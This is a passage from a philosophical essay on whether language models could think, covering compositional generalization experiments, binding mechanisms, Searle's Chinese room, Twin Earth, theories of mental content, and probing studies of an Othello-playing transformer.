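The best-known experiment is by Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*. They invented a small language whose sentences stand for rows of coloured discs. Suppose "dax" means a red disc, "wif" a green one, "lug" a blue one and "zup" a pink one. Three other words are instructions:

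| Word | What it does | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| fep | repeats the disc before it three times | dax fep | red red red |
| blicket | puts the disc before it on both sides of the disc after it | wif blicket dax | green red green |
| kiki | reverses the order of what comes before and after it | dax kiki lug | blue red |

Twenty-five people saw 14 examples and then had to work out the answers to 10 new sentences, such as "wif blicket dax kiki lug" (blue green red green). Their answers were exactly right 80.7% of the time overall, and 72.5% of the time when the correct answer was longer than any in the examples.

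The network was a small transformer with about 1.4 million weights. Lake and Baroni trained it on 100,000 miniature languages of this sort, each with its own randomly generated rules. They called the procedure meta-learning for compositionality. Because the words changed meaning from one language to the next, memorising their meanings didn't help. The network had to infer the meanings from the examples it was given and apply them to a word, like "zup", that had appeared only on its own. Lake and Baroni then froze the weights and tested the network on the language that people had learned.

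The most systematic network from ten training runs got every sentence right when it gave its most probable answer. When it picked answers at random according to their probabilities, it scored 82.4%, close to the human figure, and 77.8% on the longer answers. It also made some of the same mistakes as people, such as giving one disc for each word. Lake and Baroni had deliberately mixed errors of these kinds into the training, at about the rate people made them, which makes the resemblance less impressive.

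On existing benchmarks, meta-learning improved some kinds of generalization but not others. In one test, a network sees a single example of "jump" and must then carry out commands like "jump around right twice and walk thrice". An ordinary transformer got 99% of these commands wrong, while the same design trained with meta-learning got 0.22% wrong. But the meta-trained network got everything wrong on commands that needed longer outputs than those in training and on sentences with new kinds of structure. Millière and Buckner describe later work suggesting that failures with new structures come partly from quirks in the benchmark's notation for meanings. Standard transformers did much better once researchers removed those quirks.

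### What the network had not learned

Lake and Baroni concluded that they had met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge. Goodale and Mascarenhas tested a version of Lake and Baroni's network trained only on correct answers. They used 100 randomly generated sentences from the language people had learned, and tried each sentence with every pairing of words and colours. The network got 51 sentences right with every pairing, 24 with only some pairings, and 25 with none.

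The network often got one sentence wrong, "wif blicket zup kiki zup fep", which should give three pink discs followed by green, pink, green. It had no trouble with "zup blicket zup kiki zup fep", which has the same structure, but the answer there is six pink discs, so a network could put the parts in the wrong order and still be right. Success also depended on which colour appeared only on its own in the examples. With the examples in a fixed order, the network solved the harder sentence 62% of the time if that colour was green and 16% if it was yellow.

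The oddest result came from changing how often "fep" repeats a disc. In training, every rule produced between two and eight discs. The network could learn to repeat a disc up to eight times, though less reliably as the number rose, but it couldn't learn to repeat it nine times, or just once. When Goodale and Mascarenhas trained new networks without any rules that produced four discs, those networks couldn't reliably learn to repeat a disc four times, even though their training had included rules that produced three and five.

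Lake and Baroni had set aside 200 languages to check the network during training. Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, found that 179 of them use a combination of rules that had already come up in training, if one ignores which word goes with which colour or rule. The network might therefore have memorised the combinations and learned only to match them to the new words. On its three worst languages it scored 41%, 52% and 54%. In the worst, it treated a word for "twice" as if it meant "thrice", apparently because the only example of "twice" also contained "thrice".

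People make mistakes too, as their score of 80.7% shows, and nobody has given them these harder tests. Still, it's hard to imagine a person who can repeat something eight times but not nine. Lake and Baroni say their method works only when a new language resembles the ones in training. I think they showed that practice can make a standard network much more systematic, but not that it gives the network a general rule.

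These failures are not good evidence about present language models, which are much larger and learn from far more varied material. Lake and Baroni tested GPT-4 on their task in 2023 and it got 58%, but AI systems have since proved open mathematical conjectures, which requires long chains of new combinations of symbols.

Even perfect scores wouldn't fully answer Fodor and Pylyshyn, however. Goodale and Mascarenhas imagine a language with four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A speaker who had memorised a list of all four would be perfectly systematic, but the list wouldn't explain why no speaker has only three. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, a 2025 survey, similarly distinguishes systematic behaviour from systematic representations. The same distinction separates Block's table of conversations from a program that stores a name once and looks it up.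 Researchers have to examine a network's internal representations to find out whether they are systematic too.

### Circuits that bind

A system that handles structured thoughts must keep track of which thing fills which role, or which value belongs to which variable. Millière and Buckner describe two studies that found that networks could do this after ordinary training.

In 2023, Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt studied how language models keep track of which things in a text go together. Suppose a model is given a text in which Alice lives in France and Bob lives in Thailand. The model represents Alice and France with different vectors, but adds the same vector, a "binding ID", to both. Bob and Thailand share a different binding ID. To answer a question about where Bob lives, the model can find the place that has Bob's binding ID. When Feng and Steinhardt swapped the binding IDs, the model's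 answers changed accordingly.

This is simpler than Smolensky's method because it uses addition but no multiplication. Addition is enough because a transformer keeps a separate vector for each token, so each tag stays with its token. If the model had to combine the whole sentence into one vector, addition would lose track of which tag belonged to which token.

In 2025 Yiwei Wu and colleagues trained a transformer on short computer programs in which one variable may take its value from another, as in "a = 5, b = a". To give the value of b, the network had to follow the chain back to 5 and ignore other chains in the same program. Early in training it relied on a shortcut that favoured the first few lines. Later it developed a general method, using its internal vectors as a memory with addresses that it could write to and read from. Gallistel and King think neuroscientists have overlooked roughly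 this kind of memory in the brain.

These results weaken Fodor and McLaughlin's second objection, because nobody designed the binding into either network. They also meet a stricter standard than test scores, since the researchers changed the internal states and saw the answers change. But the results cover only particular tasks, and a model that binds people to countries correctly may make mistakes in a more complicated story. Millière and Buckner think it is still debatable whether such mechanisms amount to a classical architecture. If Aydede is right, it is enough for the parts and their arrangement to control what happens next, as they do on these tasks.

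### Is there a language of thought in people?

The classical K matters only if people think in structured symbols, and the fact that a network can learn to bind variables doesn't show that they do. Jake Quilty-Dunn, Nicolas Porot and Eric Mandelbaum set out the modern case in *The Best Game in Town* (2023). They say that a language of thought has six typical properties:

- It has separate parts.
- The parts keep their identity when they change roles.
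- It applies predicates to things, as in "the cow is brown".
- It has logical operators such as "not" and "or".
- Its sentences can feed into many different inferences.
- Its symbols can be abstract, so that one symbol covers cows of every shape and colour.

A photograph of a brown cow has hardly any of these properties. No part of it shows the brown color without the cow, and a photograph cannot show that there is not a cow in the field.

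Since a representation could have some of the six properties without the others, Quilty-Dunn and colleagues argue that repeatedly finding them together in different areas of psychology is evidence for a single underlying format. They draw on research into how adults track moving objects, how people form unreflective attitudes, and how infants and animals reason. In one kind of experiment, someone hides a treat in one of two cups, then shows that one is empty. Many animals go straight to the other, as if they had reasoned "it's in A or B, it's not in A, so it's in B".

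Critics reply that an animal could succeed by avoiding the empty cup. A harder version uses two pairs of cups with one treat in each pair. When the experimenter shows that one cup is empty, its partner must contain a treat, while each cup in the other pair has only an even chance of containing one. An animal that only avoided the empty cup would choose among the other three at random. But an animal that roughly estimated the odds for each cup could pass this test too, without any inner symbol for "or".

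Trained networks raise a more general difficulty. Binding IDs let a model keep the same representation of Alice whether she is the one living in France or the one moving away, which looks like the second property on the list. So does the monkeys' reuse of one pattern of activity for colour in two different tasks. If a system can have these properties without anyone building in symbols, finding them in people is weaker evidence for the classical theory. Supporters can reasonably answer that such a system has acquired a language of thought, but this makes the hypothesis easier to satisfy and less of a rival to connectionism.

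### Knowing what is relevant

Fodor himself thought the classical theory left out a central part of thinking. He set out the problem in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983) and returned to it in *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000).

Suppose someone hears that there will be no wind tomorrow. If she was going to sail to Chicago, she needs a new plan, but if she was going to drive, the news makes no difference. The inner sentence "there will be no wind tomorrow" has the same parts in the same order either way. A classical process responds to the form of the sentences it operates on, and the form of this one doesn't indicate how much it matters, which depends on what else she believes and wants. We also can't limit in advance what might be relevant, since a fact about plants could one day bear on a theory about stars.

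Facts often matter only in combination, so a program couldn't reliably judge the relevance of new information by checking it against each of a person's beliefs separately. It would also have to check combinations, and a million beliefs form about 500 billion pairs, before counting groups of three. The program could use rules of thumb to decide where to look, but choosing the right rule would itself require a judgement of relevance. Fodor concluded that classical computation might explain specialised systems such as early vision, which use a limited stock of information, but that nobody knew how the rest of the mind worked. He didn't think connectionism was the answer either.

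Kirk Ludwig and Susan Schneider replied in 2008 that a program doesn't have to consider each sentence in isolation. Each step may be local, but a series of steps can cover as much of the system as the programmer likes. If so, the difficulty is how long the steps take. People also solve the problem imperfectly, overlooking relevant facts all the time, so a theory of human thinking only has to explain how they solve it fairly well.

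Language models now provide one. A current model can identify which of the two trips to Chicago the forecast affects, and it can do the same for many other subjects that nobody prepared it for, without searching through a list of beliefs. For each token, the attention mechanism scores all the earlier tokens at once for how much they should count, and training has shaped the vectors so that useful tokens tend to score highly. The model's weights hold what it learned about boats and cars, and they take part in processing any text it receives.

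The approximation has gaps beyond its sensitivity to how a problem is worded. Fodor was also concerned with how a new fact should change the rest of a person's beliefs. Because a model's weights normally stay fixed in use, a surprising fact in a conversation doesn't revise what the model learned in training. At best, the model works out the fact's consequences as they come up, although people may often do no more than that.

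This success supports the broad form of the computational theory. Fodor's problem was one of the best reasons to think that the most flexible part of human thought might not be computation, and computers now do much of what he thought computation couldn't explain. This doesn't show that brains do it the same way.

The effect on the classical version is more mixed. A chip running a language model only manipulates strings of bits by local rules, so local rules were never the obstacle. But those strings stand for numbers, whereas the symbols in the classical theory stand for things like wind and Chicago. In a language model, the learned weights, not rules for manipulating such symbols, pick out what matters. A classicist could use a network to select what matters and symbols to reason about it. K would then have to include the network's part as well. Otherwise, it would leave out what Fodor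 considered most distinctive of human intelligence, and it would be hard to believe that K was sufficient for thinking.

Connectionists have gained the most, though not all of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* distinguishes "radical" connectionists, who want to eliminate symbols from the science of the mind, from "implementational" ones, who think that the brain's network runs a symbol processor. The binding circuits are awkward for the radicals because they suggest that a network trained only to get the right answers may develop something like variables. The encyclopedia adds that, because mixed designs are possible, whether the brain processes symbols may be a matter of degree. If the same is true of a language model, premise 3 has no simple answer on the classical version, because a model might carry out K when it works through a short program and only roughly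 approximate it when it follows a long story.

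## Whether computing is enough for meaning

Even if a language model keeps track of who loves whom as reliably as any person does, something has to make one of its inner states stand for John and another for Chicago. A thought is always about something, so Premise 2, that whatever carries out K thinks, implies that carrying out K is enough to make inner states stand for things. Philosophers call this aboutness "intentionality", and they call what a thought is about, or what it means, its "content". The best-known argument that no computation can supply content is Searle's, published ten years before he wrote about his wall.

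### The Chinese room

Searle's target was a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burnt, and he storms out without paying. The program can answer that the man didn't eat the hamburger, although the story doesn't mention this. To do so, the program relies on a "script", a stored outline of what usually happens in restaurants. Some AI researchers held that such programs literally understand the stories, a position Searle calls "strong AI".

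In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) imagines carrying out a computer program by hand. He knows no Chinese and is locked in a room. People outside pass him three batches of Chinese writing, which they call a script, a story and questions. They also give him rules in English, which he uses to identify the characters purely by shape and choose which ones to pass back. His replies become so good that nobody outside can distinguish them from a native speaker's. His answers to questions about English stories look just as good to people outside, but he understands those stories and not a word of the Chinese ones. Since the computer does nothing that he isn't doing, he concludes that it doesn't understand the Chinese stories either.

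Searle (1990), in *Is the brain's mind a computer program?*, turns this into a numbered argument:

1. Programs are formal. They specify what to do with symbols by shape alone (syntax).
2. Minds have contents (semantics).
3. Syntax does not amount to semantics and is not enough to produce it.

Therefore, no program is enough by itself for a mind.

The room is meant to support the third of these axioms, as Searle calls them. He adds that if he got bored, he could read the Chinese symbols as moves in a game of chess, while someone looking in the window read them as stock-market predictions. Nothing about the shuffling of shapes would favour one reading over another. The same is true of a very simple circuit whose output voltage is high only when both of its inputs are high. It computes AND if high voltage means "true", but OR if high voltage means "false", because its output is then false only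 when both inputs are false.

Searle thinks machines can think, because brains are machines, and he leaves open whether things made of other materials could think too. He denies only that running a program could be enough for thinking. If he is right, premise 2 is false whatever program K is.

Searle thinks his argument also applies to neural networks. He imagines a "Chinese gym" full of English speakers who do the work of a network's units and connections. One person working alone could compute whatever the gym computes, so Searle sees no reason why the gym should understand more than that person does. By the same reasoning, a person could run a language model by hand, but a model that uses a trillion weights for every token needs about two trillion multiplications and additions per token, which would take more than 60,000 years at one a second.

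### Does anything in the room understand?

Defenders of strong AI most often answer Searle with the "systems reply", which says that he is only one part of the system, like a computer's processor, and that the whole system of man, rule book and scratch paper understands Chinese. Searle responds that he could memorise the rules, do the calculations in his head and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't know the Chinese word for hamburger.

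But something in a person's head can have an ability that the person lacks. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, Jack Copeland gives the example of brain processes that solve difficult equations when someone catches a cricket ball. David Cole imagines people outside the room asking personal questions in Chinese, such as "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?" The answers would come from the program and its data, so they would not describe Searle. If anyone understands the Chinese, it is someone other than Searle, and his ignorance is no evidence about that other mind. Cole's version, known as the virtual mind reply, requires only that running the program could create a mind distinct from the man and the hardware, much as one games console can run several characters with different abilities.

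Searle objects that the only reason to believe in this second mind is the quality of the answers, and whether good answers are enough is the point in dispute. He also says that if having inputs, outputs and a program in between were enough for understanding, his stomach would understand things too. A defender of premise 2 can answer that the stomach doesn't carry out K, but Searle's first objection is fair. The systems reply shows that Searle's failure to understand is compatible with understanding somewhere else, so the room no longer supports axiom 3, but the reply doesn't show that axiom 3 is false.

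Churchland and Churchland (1990), in *Could a Machine Think?*, agree with Searle that the room doesn't understand Chinese, but reject axiom 3, which they say assumes what he needs to prove. They compare him to an imaginary critic of James Clerk Maxwell, who suggested in 1864 that light consists of electromagnetic waves. The critic waves a magnet up and down in a dark room, sees nothing, and declares that electricity and magnetism could never be enough for light. Maxwell was right, but the magnet was moving about 10¹⁵ times too slowly to produce visible light. Likewise, the Churchlands argue, failing to see meaning in the room doesn't establish what symbol manipulation can or cannot produce.

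Searle replies that electromagnetic waves could turn out to be light because they have physical effects, whereas formal symbols have no power except to bring about the next step of the program. Chalmers and the philosopher Daniel Dennett answer that this describes a program that isn't running, but in a running computer, voltages cause other voltages. Chalmers parodies Searle's argument by reasoning that recipes are syntactic, syntax isn't enough for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe isn't enough to make a cake.

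The parody shows that axiom 1, which is about programs, doesn't by itself support any conclusion about the machines that run them. Premise 2 is about systems that carry out K, so Searle's argument, as it stands, doesn't refute it. But his chess example still raises a problem for running machines. The AND circuit is a physical device, but its causes and effects don't settle whether its high voltage means "true" or "false".

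### Robots and simulated brains

Supporters of the "robot reply" try to settle such questions by connecting the computer to the outside world. They propose putting it inside a robot with a camera and limbs, so that it can see hamburgers and pick them up. Searle answers that the camera would only send in more symbols. If he sat inside the robot following rules, some of the characters he received might come from the camera and some he sent out might move the legs, but he would not know this.

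Fodor accepted that running the right program isn't enough for having beliefs, but thought Searle had dismissed the robot reply too quickly. Even if a man shuffling papers may be the wrong sort of link between a symbol and the world, it doesn't follow that every link is wrong. Searle's better point is that the robot reply gives up the position it was supposed to defend. Its supporters accept axiom 3, that syntax isn't sufficient for semantics, and look for meaning in the system's connections with its surroundings. If they are right, a robot might understand, but not simply because it carries out a computation.

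Other critics suggest a program that simulates every nerve firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker. This "brain simulator reply" directly challenges axiom 3, because the computation is supposed to be enough by itself. Searle responds by imagining a man who opens and closes valves in a huge system of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse. He finds it absurd that the pipes, or the man and the pipes together, could understand Chinese. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the man's ignorance no longer supports this conclusion, since he is only working the valves. The conclusion depends on the intuition that plumbing can't understand anything, but a brain might seem just as incapable of understanding to someone small enough to walk around inside it.

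A simulation of a Chinese speaker's brain also has an unusual advantage because it copies patterns that formed while that person was eating, shopping and talking to other people. Whether the copy's states are about hamburgers may depend on whether the person's past connections to the world can give those states meaning.

### Twin Earth

Putnam gave the most influential reason for thinking that connections outside the head do count toward meaning. In *Meaning and reference* (1973), he argues that two common assumptions cannot both be true. One is that knowing what a word means is just being in a certain psychological state. The other is that a word's meaning determines what the word applies to.

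Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, that is just like ours except that the clear liquid in its rivers and taps is a different compound, XYZ, instead of H₂O. People there speak English and call this liquid "water". In 1750, before anyone knew water's chemistry, a man on Earth and his counterpart on Twin Earth could have had exactly the same thoughts and experiences as far as either could tell. Yet the Earth man's word "water" applied to H₂O and his counterpart's to XYZ. If somebody had brought a bottle of XYZ to Earth, the Earth man would have been wrong to call it water. Putnam concluded that "'meanings' just ain't in the head!" Human bodies contain water, so the two men couldn't be perfect duplicates, but the same story works with a substance that bodies don't contain.

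The point applies to beliefs as well as words. When the two men think that water puts out fires, one has a belief about H₂O and the other about XYZ.

Suppose two identical chips run the same program, which sounds an alarm whenever a number goes above 50. One is wired to a thermometer in a greenhouse and the other to a counter at a theatre door. The same chip state means "too hot" in the greenhouse and "too crowded" at the theatre. If thoughts also get their content from what a system is connected to, two systems can carry out the same computation and understand different things, so a complete description of the computation won't settle what either of them understands.

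A defender of premise 2 can accept this and say that K makes a system a thinker, while its surroundings determine what it thinks about. Twin Earth doesn't rule that out, since both men are surrounded by a liquid that they see and drink. Other cases are harder to accommodate, such as Putnam's 1981 example of a brain in a vat, connected only to a computer that feeds it a virtual world. He argued that the brain couldn't wonder whether it was a brain in a vat, because its words "brain" and "vat" would not refer to brains or vats.

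The philosopher Fred Dretske went further and held that real content requires the right history. Suppose lightning strikes a swamp and by chance creates a molecule-for-molecule copy of a living person. This "Swampman" walks and talks like the original, but he hasn't learned anything and has no ancestors who survived by getting things right. Dretske concludes that Swampman only appears to have beliefs. Swampman carries out the same computations as the original, so if Dretske is right, premise 2 is false. Many people find it hard to accept that someone who asks for a glass of water, drinks it and says thank you has no beliefs.

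There are also doubts about Twin Earth itself. According to lecture notes from the University of Washington, the whole argument depends on the intuition that XYZ is not water. *Thoughts on Twin Earth* argues that there are several senses in which meanings are in the head after all. In *Comment on Fodor's 'Cognitive Science and the Twin Earth Problem'*, Putnam says that he would translate the Twin Earth word as "water", and that whether he added a footnote about XYZ would depend on why he was translating. But he thinks a dictionary should treat words that apply to different things as having different meanings.

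One compromise is that thoughts have two kinds of content. The two men share a "narrow" content, roughly that the clear drinkable stuff around here puts out fires, but differ in "wide" content. If computation determines the narrow kind, as it might, a limited version of premise 2 would hold. But narrow content may still need some connection to the world, since the man's idea of "drinkable stuff" also has to be about something.

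### Information, use and error

Millière and Buckner find that theorists who explain content in physical terms, despite many disagreements, have converged on two conditions for representation. A state in a system must carry information about what it represents, and the system must use that information to guide what it does. Tree rings carry information about a tree's age, but they don't represent the age to the tree, because the tree doesn't use that information.

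"Carrying information" has a strict and a loose definition. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, attribute the strict one to Dretske. Given suitable background conditions, a state s carries the information that p if and only if

P(p | s) = 1,

meaning that p is certain to be true whenever the system is in s. On the loose definition, s only has to make p more probable than it would otherwise be. Neither definition is enough for representation. A state that meets the strict one is never wrong, and a state that meets the loose one carries information about a great many things at once. Smoke raises the probability of a fire, a barbecue and the arrival of a fire engine.

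A representation must be able to be wrong, because otherwise representing something would be no different from merely being affected by it. Suppose certain cells in a frog's brain fire when a fly goes past, and occasionally when a bee does. If the cells represent whatever makes them fire, they represent "fly or bee", and the frog makes no mistake when it snaps at a bee.

The usual solution appeals to function. A heart has the function of pumping blood even when it fails to, and a state represents what it has the function of responding to, even when something else sets it off. Natural selection, learning or a designer's intentions can give a state its function. If the frog's cells have the function of detecting flies, a bee that sets them off causes an error.

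A language model can make errors in this sense. To continue "The keys to the cabinet" correctly, it has to register that the subject is plural. If the word "cabinet" switches the state that normally tracks this to singular, and the model writes "is", it has misrepresented the subject. Researchers can test for such states by reading them with probes and then changing them. But being plural is a fact about the text, and it is harder to say whether a model could have a state that is about actual keys.

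### What text can supply

Harnad raised this difficulty in 1990, before today's language models existed, and called it the grounding problem. Millière and Buckner explain it with a dictionary. Someone who tried to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese would go from one unknown word to the next without ever connecting the words to the things they stand for. A model that learns only from text seems to be in the same position.

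In 2020 Emily Bender and Alexander Koller used the problem to argue that such a model can't learn meaning at all. In their thought experiment, which Goldstein and Levinstein recount, two people on separate islands exchange messages by underwater cable while a very intelligent octopus listens in. The octopus has never seen the islands, but it learns the patterns in the messages well enough to imitate one of the people. Then one of the islanders invents a catapult and describes it to the other. Bender and Koller think the octopus won't understand what a catapult is or predict how it works.

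Goldstein and Levinstein doubt that the octopus story settles the question. A clever enough octopus could form hypotheses about what sort of world would produce the messages, just as scientists form hypotheses about particles they cannot see. Text also contains more clues than the dictionary comparison suggests. Besides definitions, it includes travel guides, repair manuals and arguments about football, which contain patterns that result from how the world is.

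Bender and Koller argue that a system trained only on form cannot learn meaning, and they predicted that such a system would fail a sensitive enough test. The prediction now looks weaker, since current models can answer detailed questions about a device that somebody has just described to them. But many of these models were trained on images as well as text. Good answers also wouldn't refute the claim about meaning, because Searle's room gives perfect answers by stipulation and, he argues, still understands nothing.

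Whether the claim about meaning is right depends on what gives a state its content. On a simple causal theory, a state represents cats because cats cause it. Cats don't directly cause anything in a language model. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that cats cause people to write about cats, and that this writing shapes the model, so the causal chain is only longer. They add that a representation need not be an effect of what it represents. A barometer can represent a coming storm because a fall in air pressure causes both the reading and the storm.

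A long causal chain makes it hard to tell which link a state is about. When a user types "cat", the cause of the model's state could be the word, the user's thought or the animals that people originally named. Human vision raises the same question, since a cat affects a person only through light and nerve signals. Fodor proposed that an idea is about the cause on which its other causes depend. A painted mule may trigger someone's idea of a zebra, but only because zebras do, so the idea is about zebras. It isn't obvious that this helps with a model trained on text, which has responded to cats only through words.

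Theories based on function offer another way to choose among the links. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training is a kind of selection because it keeps the weights that reduce the model's errors. They don't think it matters that training, unlike random mutation, adjusts weights in the direction that lowers the error. The bigger question is what training selects for. Millière and Buckner accept that learning to predict the next token can give a state the function of tracking grammar, but that seems to be a function within language. On this view, the state that responds to "cat" might have the function of tracking how people use the word.

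Goldstein and Levinstein answer that representing the world may be a means of predicting text. Natural selection favours animals that leave more offspring, yet it has produced eyes that represent food and predators. Philosophers can still disagree about what a particular state represents. Toads, for example, evolved to snap at small, dark, moving objects, which are usually flies. According to Goldstein and Levinstein, the philosopher Karen Neander takes the toad's state to represent small, dark, moving objects rather than flies. The same reasoning could lead someone to conclude that a language model's states represent patterns of words, even if those patterns usually correlate with cats.

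Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière proposed in 2025 that the missing function comes from later training. When developers train a model on people's ratings of its answers, the training favours internal states that help it answer accurately. Such a state may acquire the function of carrying information about the world. A sceptic can object that raters reward answers they believe or like, so the state's function may be to track what they approve of. The objection is weaker where a program checks the answer, as it often does in mathematics and coding, but these tasks mostly concern numbers and code rather than physical things such as cats.

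On Mollo and Millière's account, a model needs neither a camera nor a body to represent the world, and having them wouldn't be enough. Goldstein and Levinstein, by contrast, treat images as a way around the grounding problem, because a model that handles both pictures and text can connect the word "cat" with photographs of cats. Searle would answer, as he did about the robot, that the model receives a photograph as more numbers.

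If content depends on function, two identical models could differ in whether they represent anything. Suppose a random-number generator happened to produce exactly the weights of a trained model. The two would give the same answers to every question, but the accidental one, like Swampman, would have no history of selection and so, on this view, would represent nothing. An ordinary copy of the trained model is different because its weights come from the original's training.

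### Maps and webs of concepts

History matters less in other theories. According to structural theories, a set of states represents a subject as a map represents a country, because relations among the states mirror relations among the things represented. This account could apply to language models, which can learn these relations from text without encountering the things themselves. Goldstein and Levinstein cite evidence that the relations among a text-trained model's states for colour words partly match people's judgements of which colours look alike.

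But matches are easy to find, and one structure can match many things. Someone who knows the distances between four towns can draw a map but can't tell which way is north, or whether the drawing is a mirror image. Four villages in another country might also be the same distances apart. Millière and Buckner therefore add that the system must exploit the match, so that its success at a task depends on it. This requirement excludes accidental resemblances but doesn't fully settle which things the structure is about. Goldstein and Levinstein accept that a complete theory of content must combine structure with something else.

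In conceptual role theories, the meaning of a concept comes from its links to other concepts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a computer state that represents kiwis because of its connections to "bird" and "flightless". This kind of theory would help premise 2 most, since a computation could supply all the links by itself. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill used it in 2022 to defend language models. They point out that "justice" and "perpetual motion machine" are meaningful although they don't refer to anything straightforward in the world. Such terms get their meaning from related concepts, and text contains a lot of evidence about how concepts are related.

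The example of "perpetual motion machine" shows that some concepts can get their meaning from others, but not that all of them could. People understand the phrase because they understand "motion" and "machine", and moving things and machines do exist.

Twin Earth is another difficulty. The two men's concepts of water have the same links to thirst, rain and rivers but apply to different liquids, so the links can't determine what the concepts apply to. Millière and Buckner describe further problems. If every link contributes to meaning, learning one new fact about kiwis slightly changes the meaning of everything connected with them, and perhaps no two people ever mean the same thing. It is also unclear whether statistical associations between words amount to the inferences the theory requires. Block's version of the theory included links to the senses and to behaviour, which a text-only model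 doesn't have in any straightforward way.

A supporter of Piantadosi and Hill could combine conceptual role and causal theories of meaning, using the first to explain narrow content and the second to explain reference. Computation would then supply only part of the meaning.

### Borrowed words

People often refer to things that they have never encountered and know little about. Putnam admitted that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" still referred to elms because other speakers could tell the difference. The philosopher Saul Kripke gave a similar account of names. Somebody names a baby, and the name passes from speaker to speaker. A person at the end of the chain can refer to Aristotle while knowing almost nothing about him, or even while believing false things about him.

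Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argued in 2024 that a language model's words could refer in the same way. Its training text comes from people whose words are already connected to things, so the model doesn't have to make those connections itself. It only has to count as a member of the linguistic community. If this is right, the dictionary comparison is misleading, because the words a model learns from human writing already refer to things.

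The main objection is that Kripke required a speaker to intend to use a name for the same thing as the person who passed it on, and it is controversial whether a language model can intend anything. Under this requirement, someone who hears the name "Aristotle" and gives it to a pet aardvark is no longer referring to the philosopher. Millière and Buckner report several replies. Steffen Koch holds that a model's design takes the place of the intention, because developers build models to continue the patterns of use in their training text. Jessica Pepp argues that the requirement is too strict, since people can pass on a name involuntarily and children can pass on names from an early age. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald compare a model to a cultural technology like a library, whose books are meaningful because of the people who wrote them.

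These replies make it plausible that a model's sentences are about real things. But a photocopied page is also about real things, and nobody thinks the photocopier understands it. The Chinese answers that Searle passes out of the room refer to hamburgers, because the people who wrote the rules used ordinary Chinese words, and his complaint was that he doesn't understand them. Borrowed reference is therefore enough to answer Bender and Koller's claim that a model's output is meaningless, but it isn't enough to answer Searle. To meet his objection, the model would need inner states with content of their own.

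Models can apparently invent a name for something, such as part of a picture they have just drawn with keyboard characters, and then keep using it correctly. Nobody passed that name down to them, which is a problem for the view that a model's words refer only by borrowing their reference from earlier users. Lederman and Mahowald respond that it may be right to credit a model with intentions if doing so gives the most workable explanation of its behaviour. Pepp suggests a more basic ability to have a particular thing in mind, which might come before anything as complicated as an intention. In the picture example, at least, the named part is in the model's input, so the model doesn't have to refer to anything outside that text.

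## What has been found inside language models

Premise 3 is that a particular AI system carries out K. Supporting it requires finding out which algorithm training produced in that system. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to do this.

### Reading activity and changing it

Suppose researchers want to know whether one layer of a model registers that the subject of a sentence is plural. They run thousands of sentences through the model, record the layer's activity each time as a list of numbers x, and label each sentence "singular" or "plural". They then train a probe. The simplest kind, a linear probe, learns a list of weights w and a constant b so that

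w · x + b

is positive for plural subjects and negative for singular ones. (The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results.) If the probe also works on new sentences, the layer contains the information in a form that a very simple calculation can extract.

A probe may learn something slightly different from what its makers intended. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, give the example of a probe for politicians, which may only detect people in general or politics in general unless the researchers choose the contrasting examples carefully.

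Even a perfect probe shows only a correlation. A network might record in two places whether a sentence's subject is plural, while its later layers use only one of those records. A probe on the other record could be right every time, even though that record has no effect on the network's output. To find out whether the network uses the information, researchers have to intervene. Millière and Buckner describe an experiment in which Lasri and colleagues erased information about singular and plural from a model's activity. The model then became worse at making verbs agree with their subjects, which is good evidence that it had been using that information.

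### A board that nobody showed the network

The best-known experiments of this kind use the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc can change colour many times in a game, so a list of past moves doesn't directly show which moves are legal now.

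Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer on lists of Othello moves such as "E3, D3, C5". The training data didn't include the rules, or the fact that there was a board, or that C4 is next to C5. One version was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, and another on about 140,000 championship games. The network's top prediction for the next move was illegal 93.29% of the time before training, 0.01% after training on the random games, and 5.17% after training on the championship games. Memorization can't explain this, because a network trained without any of the games that start with one of the four possible opening moves still predicted an illegal move only 0.02% of the time.

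Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time, but slightly more complex ones had error rates as low as 1.7%. The same complex probes were wrong about 26% of the time on a network with random weights, so their accuracy on the trained network depended partly on what it had learned.

The researchers picked a square and adjusted the network's activity until the probe reported a different disc there. They had to do this in several layers, since later layers otherwise drew on unaltered information. If the network uses its record of the board, its predictions should then fit the altered board. Over 1,000 cases, the predictions averaged 0.12 errors, counting both legal moves left out and illegal ones included. Predictions that ignored the change would have averaged 2.68. In another 1,000 cases, no legal game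 could reach the altered board, so the network can't have been recalling similar games. Its predictions in those cases averaged 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59 for predictions that ignored the change.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, discovered why earlier linear probes of the Othello network had failed. The network records each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" were right up to 99.6% of the time. A disc is black if it is "mine" and Black is to move, or if it is "yours" and White is to move. Working out its colour is therefore a version of the XOR problem, which a linear probe can't solve because it only adds up weighted inputs. So a probe can fail because researchers are looking for their own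 categories instead of the network's. Adding a single "mine" or "yours" vector to the network's activity was enough to flip a disc in its representation of the board, and its predictions of legal moves then had an average of 0.10 errors.

### A patchwork that works

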